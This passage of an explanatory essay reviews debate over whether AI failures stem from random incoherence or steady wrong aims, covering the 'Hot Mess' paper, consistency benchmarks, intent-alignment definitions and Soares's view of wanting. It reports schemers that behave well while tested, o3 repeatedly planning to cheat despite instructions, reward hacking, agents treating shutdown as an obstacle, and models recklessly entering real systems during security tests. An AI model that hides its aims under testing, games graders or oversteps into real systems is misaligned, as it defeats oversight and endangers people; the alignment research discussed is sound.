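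A toy experiment showed a clearer trend. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each network then had to descend on its own, choosing every step from the position it had reached. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

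The paper also cites a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. But the survey measured impressions, and people may have taken coherence to mean something other than low variance. One commenter gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but is far more capable.

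### What the measure can't distinguish

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that people don't normally use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In its example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, even though it makes hardly any errors and could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

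One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers now call the measure "error-incoherence". It doesn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether one mistake leads to another within an attempt, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

The post also argues against treating bias as a sign of a wrong aim. The smallest networks in the toy experiment were trained only towards the lowest point, but they missed it because they couldn't follow the path to it. Similarly, the neighbour who overwaters the cactus every day makes a consistent error despite having the right motive.

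Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, found this objection confusing and replied that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause. This is a reasonable defence of the statistic, but it doesn't help anyone use it to identify motives. Teaching people about cactuses would correct the neighbour's error but not the behaviour of the gardener who takes cuttings to sell.

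High variance is just as ambiguous. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, so varied behaviour can be part of a good strategy. Another response to the paper argues that the measure pools at least three kinds of failure:

- The model read the relevant information early on, but it no longer affected the model's decisions thousands of words later.
- The model never looked for the information, although it could have found it with one question or search.
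- The model took everything into account and still chose badly, because its values were wrong for the situation.

The response proposes two tests to tell whether a failure comes from missing information or from the model's values. The first repeats the information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had lost track of that information. If it still fails, the second test prompts it to ask for what it needs. Only failures that persist through both tests would point to the model's values. The database agent that forgot the rule about the payments tables would suit the first test. The response predicts that lost information explains most of the incoherence in long attempts, but it reports no test of this.

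Critics and researchers also disagree about schemers, models that behave well only until they can act on their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that people didn't want. But that bias can be measured only once the schemer acts on its plan. While it is cooperating with a test, any errors it makes may be ordinary random ones.

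A commenter who defended the paper gave the best reason for connecting variance with motives. If a model's skills carried over to new situations better than its intended aim did, it should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Erratic failures would then be evidence that the model isn't a capable agent with a wrong aim. This argument works only where a wrong aim would change the model's behaviour. A science question with four options gives a model little opportunity to pursue power or a grader's approval in an unintended way, so erratic answers to it reveal little about either motive. The erratic answers about disconnection are more relevant, since we might expect a model determined to avoid disconnection to answer more consistently, unless it was hiding its view.

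The post argues that the abstract emphasised the few results on model size that supported its claim. In tests with Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein counts the results differently, finding a robust positive relationship between size and incoherence in the toy experiment and the survey, and a mixed one in the language-model results. Neither count is very informative, because both give a survey of impressions and a toy network the same weight as tests of real models.

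Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the original blog post, but defended using small experiments to predict the failures of much more capable systems. Trends in total error have often held from toy systems up to large models, and Sohl-Dickstein trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This is a good argument for measuring the trend, but it gives less support to a forecast here, because the effect of model size varies between experiments. The effect of length is much more consistent.

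### Easy questions, answered almost every time

The models in the Hot Mess study are well out of date, but current ones are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

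On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These failures look like lapses by models that can do the task, and a wrong aim is unlikely to explain why a model miscounts mugs. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

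But the consistency score doesn't separate variance from bias. A model could fail the same 16 questions every time, each in a different family, and get the other 528 right every time. It would answer 97% of questions correctly but get all four variants right in only 120 of 136 families, or 88%. That is close to the best models' scores, even though this model's answer to a given question never varies. Separating variance from bias would require comparing repeated answers to the same wording with answers to different wordings.

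The researchers also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The results therefore show that simple failures still exist, but are weaker evidence of how common they are in ordinary use. The consistency score is still the more useful score for someone who relies on an agent, because small error rates add up over many decisions.

### Whether motive is the urgent half

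If most failures are lapses, competence may seem like the natural priority. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long separated competence from alignment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an "intent aligned" system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. Leike's rival definition is broader. On Christiano's definition, an assistant is aligned even if they buy apples because they wrongly believe their employer wants apples. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned.

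Rohin Shah defended dividing the problem into building an AI that tries to help and making it competent enough to succeed. Shah considers the first part more urgent. An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but these seem much less likely to cause human extinction than the actions of an AI working against people. Ordinary progress can provide much of the competence, since developers want more capable systems anyway.

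Shah also argued that small errors do less harm under this approach. The older approach was to define the right behaviour exactly and then optimise for it, so even a slight error in the definition could be disastrous, as Goodhart's law suggests. A well-motivated AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people want could ask them and avoid irreversible actions until it knew more. Shah acknowledged that the division was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

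The main reply accepts the division but denies that all the urgent problems concern motive. A well-meaning AI could give people power or new technology faster than their moral judgement could adapt. It could also produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Avoiding irreversible actions may not be enough, because the AI would need to know what people value to judge which actions are irreversible in a way that matters. The critic who made this reply considered the risks from well-meaning and badly motivated AI comparable, and estimated each at more than 20% if superhuman AI arrives within about 20 years.

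Christiano agreed that the problem was real, but guessed that working on it would do roughly a tenth as much good as working on motive. Neither of them derived these numbers from data. Even on Christiano's estimate, as he said, some people should work on competence problems of this kind.

Another objection is that nobody can say exactly what counts as trying to help. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's goals may make a bad assumption about their behaviour, arrive at a completely wrong goal and pursue it. One could describe it as trying to help but mistaken about what people want, or as pursuing something else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this hard to settle from behaviour alone. Researchers would have to find out whether the system changes course when it gets better information about people's wishes.

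An agent may also try to help only because it is rewarded for helping. The gardener who is offered $100 for every surviving plant is trying to do what the owner wants, but may stop trying when the payments end. Under Christiano's definition, the gardener is aligned while the payments last. The equivalent for a model that sides with its grader would be good behaviour that depends on being graded. A motive can therefore satisfy the definition today without being safe to rely on later.

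The evidence supports Shah's division better as a way to organise research than as a ranking of urgency. Competence has improved quickly without much help from safety researchers, as the Vending-Bench balances show. But developers mostly improve the skills that customers want and benchmarks measure. A model can get much better at programming or running a vending machine without getting any better at noticing when its arguments mislead people.

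### Accidents or steady pursuit

In the blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that has the right aim, to run a nuclear power plant, but the plant melts down because the AI gets distracted by French poetry.

Their theoretical argument is that language models aren't naturally optimisers. A model produces one word or action after another, and only a tiny fraction of the possible systems that do this would steadily pursue a fixed goal. The critical post answers that only a tiny fraction would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says it shows that developers have to work for each such property. The argument therefore doesn't show which property they will achieve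 first, and developers are working hard on agents that can stick to a goal.

The paper also splits bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The mesa part is the difference between what the model does and what its training rewarded, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. The specification part is the difference between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted, as with the boat that circled the lagoon. Hägele and colleagues worry that if designers specify the reward badly, the specification part will come to dominate, because variance and the mesa part shrink as models become more capable. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking.

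This makes their position less reassuring than the comparison to industrial accidents suggests. They chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they believe the training objective was not meaningfully wrong, so their tests had little chance of finding the bias they worry about most. When a shortcut was available in METR's tests, o3 made steady errors, repeatedly planning to cheat even when the prompt told it not to.

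The share of errors due to variance also doesn't reliably show how much of the harm is due to variance. Suppose 99% of an agent's failures are random lapses that cost $1,000 each, and the other 1% come from a steady wrong aim and cost $1 million each. The wrong aim then causes about 91% of the damage. An agent with a steady wrong aim can choose where to act and build on its earlier actions, so its failures may well do more harm, even if they are rare.

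Sohl-Dickstein makes a good counterargument. If most of a model's errors are variance, a wrong goal that one copy pursues is less likely to be shared by another copy, or by the same copy later on. Copies that each go wrong at random get in one another's way instead of working together, as they could if they shared a wrong aim. Sohl-Dickstein allows an exception for goals that training itself rewarded, which the copies may well share.

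### Whether success and wanting go together

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects the gap between what agents aim at and what they achieve to close as they improve. AI systems have been poor at long, novel projects and have shown little sign of wanting anything, and he argues that these are more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour, in which a system keeps steering towards some result despite obstacles. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they would start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long real-world projects bring many surprises, so an agent that switched to a new target after each one would seldom finish. An agent that does finish must keep returning to its target, which is what Soares calls wanting.

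Soares admits that the claim seems almost tautological. It follows fairly directly from how errors compound, since an agent that completes a long task must either almost never make errors or keep correcting them. The best models in the vending simulation kept working at their goal all year, whereas Claudius couldn't stick to its decision about discounts.

But some long tasks need accuracy more than persistence. For example, GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 numbers without meeting any obstacle it had to work around. In other cases, some of the persistence comes from the model's harness. The connection between long tasks and persistence is strongest for the kind of work Soares has in mind, where nobody can foresee the obstacles.

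Soares adds that an agent may not pursue the target its designers trained it on, and thinks its aim is very unlikely to be exactly what they intended. Like Turner, Soares points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who invented contraception. An agent might similarly acquire a mix of aims that happened to earn reward in training. If people then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle.

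This second claim matters much more for risk, but the evidence for it is weaker. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn a different aim from the intended one, and the o3 snapshots show that training can strengthen a model's concern with its grader. Neither shows that this nearly always happens. Later vending results also count against a simple link between persistence and ruthlessness. GPT-6 Astra earned more than Opus 5 without the testers catching it in a lie, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude. Their persistence seems to have had limits, but a simulated shop can't show whether those limits would hold in a serious conflict with the people in charge.

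Soares's view is compatible with most of what Hägele and colleagues measured. Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, so it can stay high while the agent completes more and more long tasks. Suppose an agent's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.05 while incoherence rises from 80% to 90%. Its variance falls from 0.32 to 0.045, so the agent is far steadier, even though random lapses make up a larger share of its remaining error. The two positions disagree about which failures will do the most harm, which repeated test questions don't measure.

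### A mistake that suited the task

Some failures do not fit neatly into any of these positions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told the tests were simulated. Anthropic had first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the setting was real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had a goal beyond the assigned task.

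By Christiano's definition, a model that made an honest mistake about the setting would still be aligned. But if these models were simply bad at telling real systems from simulated ones, we might expect them to have erred towards caution fairly often. They tended to interpret the evidence in the way that let them continue, which suggests that the aim of finishing the task influenced their conclusions. They kept track of their task, unlike in the power-plant example, and they weren't pursuing an aim of their own, which is what Soares fears. Under Shah's division, judging evidence would fall under competence, but more knowledge about computer systems might not have helped much, because the models already had good evidence and discounted it.
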